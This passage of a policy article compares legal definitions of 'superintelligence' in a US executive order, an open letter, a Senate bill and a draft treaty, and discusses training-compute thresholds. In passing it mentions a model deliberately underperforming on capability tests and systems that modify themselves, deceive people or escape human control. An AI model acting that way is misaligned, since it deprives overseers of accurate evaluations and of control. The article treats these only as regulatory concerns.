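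So far agencies have applied the order unevenly. The standards agency NIST has given a page it first posted in 2017 the new title *Super intelligence*, but the page still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects that one of its offices listed have "AI" in their names. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department extended the change to emails, speeches and job titles but preserved legal language and historical records. The FBI's website, by contrast, altered a quotation from the defence authorisation act for the 2019 fiscal year, changing "any artificial system" to "any super system", according to *Artificial Intelligence Has a New Name* (Schlangen, 2026).

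None of this changes which technologies federal law covers, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The more immediate problem is that a company may soon receive a federal document about "SI" and have to work out whether it refers to the same systems as the "AI" in its contracts and in state law. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey expects the two terms to mean the same thing in some settings, but not necessarily in all.

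### The definition still to come

The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and any changes to existing laws that use the term "AI". No proposal appears to have become public by December 6, but the order only requires Kratsios to send it to the president, so he may have done so privately. Congress would have to pass the proposal before it could change any statute.

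The proposal could have much larger effects than the renaming. The order requires the new definition to reflect the capabilities of frontier systems, a far higher standard than the present statute sets. Schlangen warns that if the new definition replaced the old one, everyday government algorithms could fall outside the rules for federal AI. For example, a program that an agency uses to pick out benefit claims for investigation is AI under the present statute because it makes recommendations. A clerk with a checklist could do the same work, so the program probably wouldn't meet a definition written for frontier systems, even though its mistakes could leave a family without income.

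Schlangen recommends a separate category for frontier systems and a clause that keeps existing rules in force for everything else. He also wants the White House to publish a table of every law, regulation and standard contract clause the new definition would affect. This seems the right solution. The separate category would also roughly restore the distinction people made before the order, when they used "AI" for the whole field and "superintelligence" for its most capable systems.

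### Texts that keep the comparison with people

Three other texts, all from the autumn of 2025, use the word in a sense closer to its older one. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which would last at least until the public strongly supported development and most scientists agreed it would be safe and controllable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. More than 71,000 people have signed the letter, but it has no legal force.

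The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't define superintelligence in the sentence that people signed. Its introductory paragraph comes closest, describing AI companies' goal as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This leaves open how large a lead is significant, and whether "all humans" means each person separately or everyone working together. That is acceptable in a petition, because its signatories only have to agree on a direction, but a court would need a more precise definition.

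The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025, has a longer definition. Under the bill, an artificial superintelligence is AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended settings and towards broad objectives.
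- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

The second condition is lenient because a system only has to match people, and only at most tasks. Much of what other authors call AGI would meet it. The other two conditions partly offset this by requiring independence and a kind of danger, which Bostrom and most later authors leave out of the definition. The bill has not become law and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

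The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research. The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI whose cognitive performance is so far above human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

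This definition still compares AI with people, but it sets how far ahead the AI must be by what that lead would let it do. A system that was excellent at biology and deception but very poor at tax law could qualify. That suits a treaty meant to prevent extinction, but it makes the definition almost impossible to test, because a successful test could kill the people running it, and a failed one would show only that the system had not succeeded that time.

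### Four definitions and three systems

The differences are easiest to see when all four definitions are applied to a spam filter that learns from examples, a chess program such as Stockfish, and an imaginary system that outperforms every expert at all desk work.

| Text | Spam filter | Chess program | Desk-work system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | No | Yes, if its lead is significant |
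| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No | No | Probably |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | No | No | Only if it could destroy humanity |

The order covers the chess program because it makes decisions in a virtual environment, the board. The program plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, but that is irrelevant under the order and isn't enough to qualify it under the other texts, because chess is a single, harmless task.

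The desk-work system easily passes the bill's test of ability. Desk work includes projects that last for years, as well as programming and AI research, so the system could presumably improve its own code. Its owners might try to avoid the definition by making the system stop after an hour and forget everything. But if an engineer could remove those limits in an afternoon, the system should still fall under the words "easily be modified".

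The answer is harder to give under the institute's draft, because carrying out a catastrophe, unlike planning one, takes laboratories, money and people who can be hired or deceived. The same software might qualify as a superintelligence with a bank account and an internet connection, but not without them. A cautious inspector would probably consider what the system could do if it escaped, and treat it as a superintelligence.

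### Training compute as a stand-in

A ban on developing superintelligence has to apply before the system exists, when nobody can test whether it outperforms people. Regulators therefore often use something they can measure in advance, usually training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

For a language model, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it is trained on. A model with 400 billion adjustable values and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Whether that is a lot depends on the law.

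| Law or proposal | Threshold, in operations | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | 10²⁴ | Training is prohibited |
| European Union's AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The model counts as a "frontier model" |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ | The developer must submit the system for government testing |

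The example model would be illegal under the draft treaty and subject to extra duties in Europe, but it would fall below both American thresholds. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a developer's duties depend on the 10²⁶ threshold, not on the bill's elaborate definition of superintelligence, which mainly describes what the government's evaluators should watch for.

Compute has advantages as a measure. Developers know roughly how much they will use before they start, and inspectors can check the figure from the number of chips and the time they run. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching 10²⁶ takes about 290 days. Such checks matter especially for a treaty between countries that don't trust each other, and Scher and colleagues make verification a central part of theirs. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of ability, but it can't make its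 training run look smaller. Compute is also related to ability, since larger models tend to score higher on many benchmarks.

The compute threshold doesn't compare a system's abilities with those of people. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays only Go, took roughly 10²³ operations to train, which is within the range of 10²² to 10²⁴ that the draft treaty would have inspectors monitor. The AI Act does refer to ability, but it compares models with the most advanced existing models, so in principle a model could count as "high-impact" without coming near human performance at most work.

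The opposite error, missing a highly capable system, is more worrying. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of ten in about 2.1 years. A system that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would then need only 10²⁵, so it would fall below a fixed American threshold while being equally capable. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which may give it much of the same ability with far less computing. Training compute also stays the same whether a company runs one copy of a finished model or a million, although a million copies working together might outperform a whole research field.

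Regulators can lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve, and the European Commission has the power to adjust its own. But a lower threshold covers more systems like AlphaGo Zero. Regulators could also use compute to decide which models to examine, and then test what those models can do.

The United States has moved towards testing ability directly. In June 2026, according to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the government planned a voluntary scheme in which the National Security Agency would use a secret benchmark to identify frontier models. Developers could ask whether a model they were still building was likely to qualify. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for companies to train their models for the test, but outsiders also cannot tell whether it compares AI with people.
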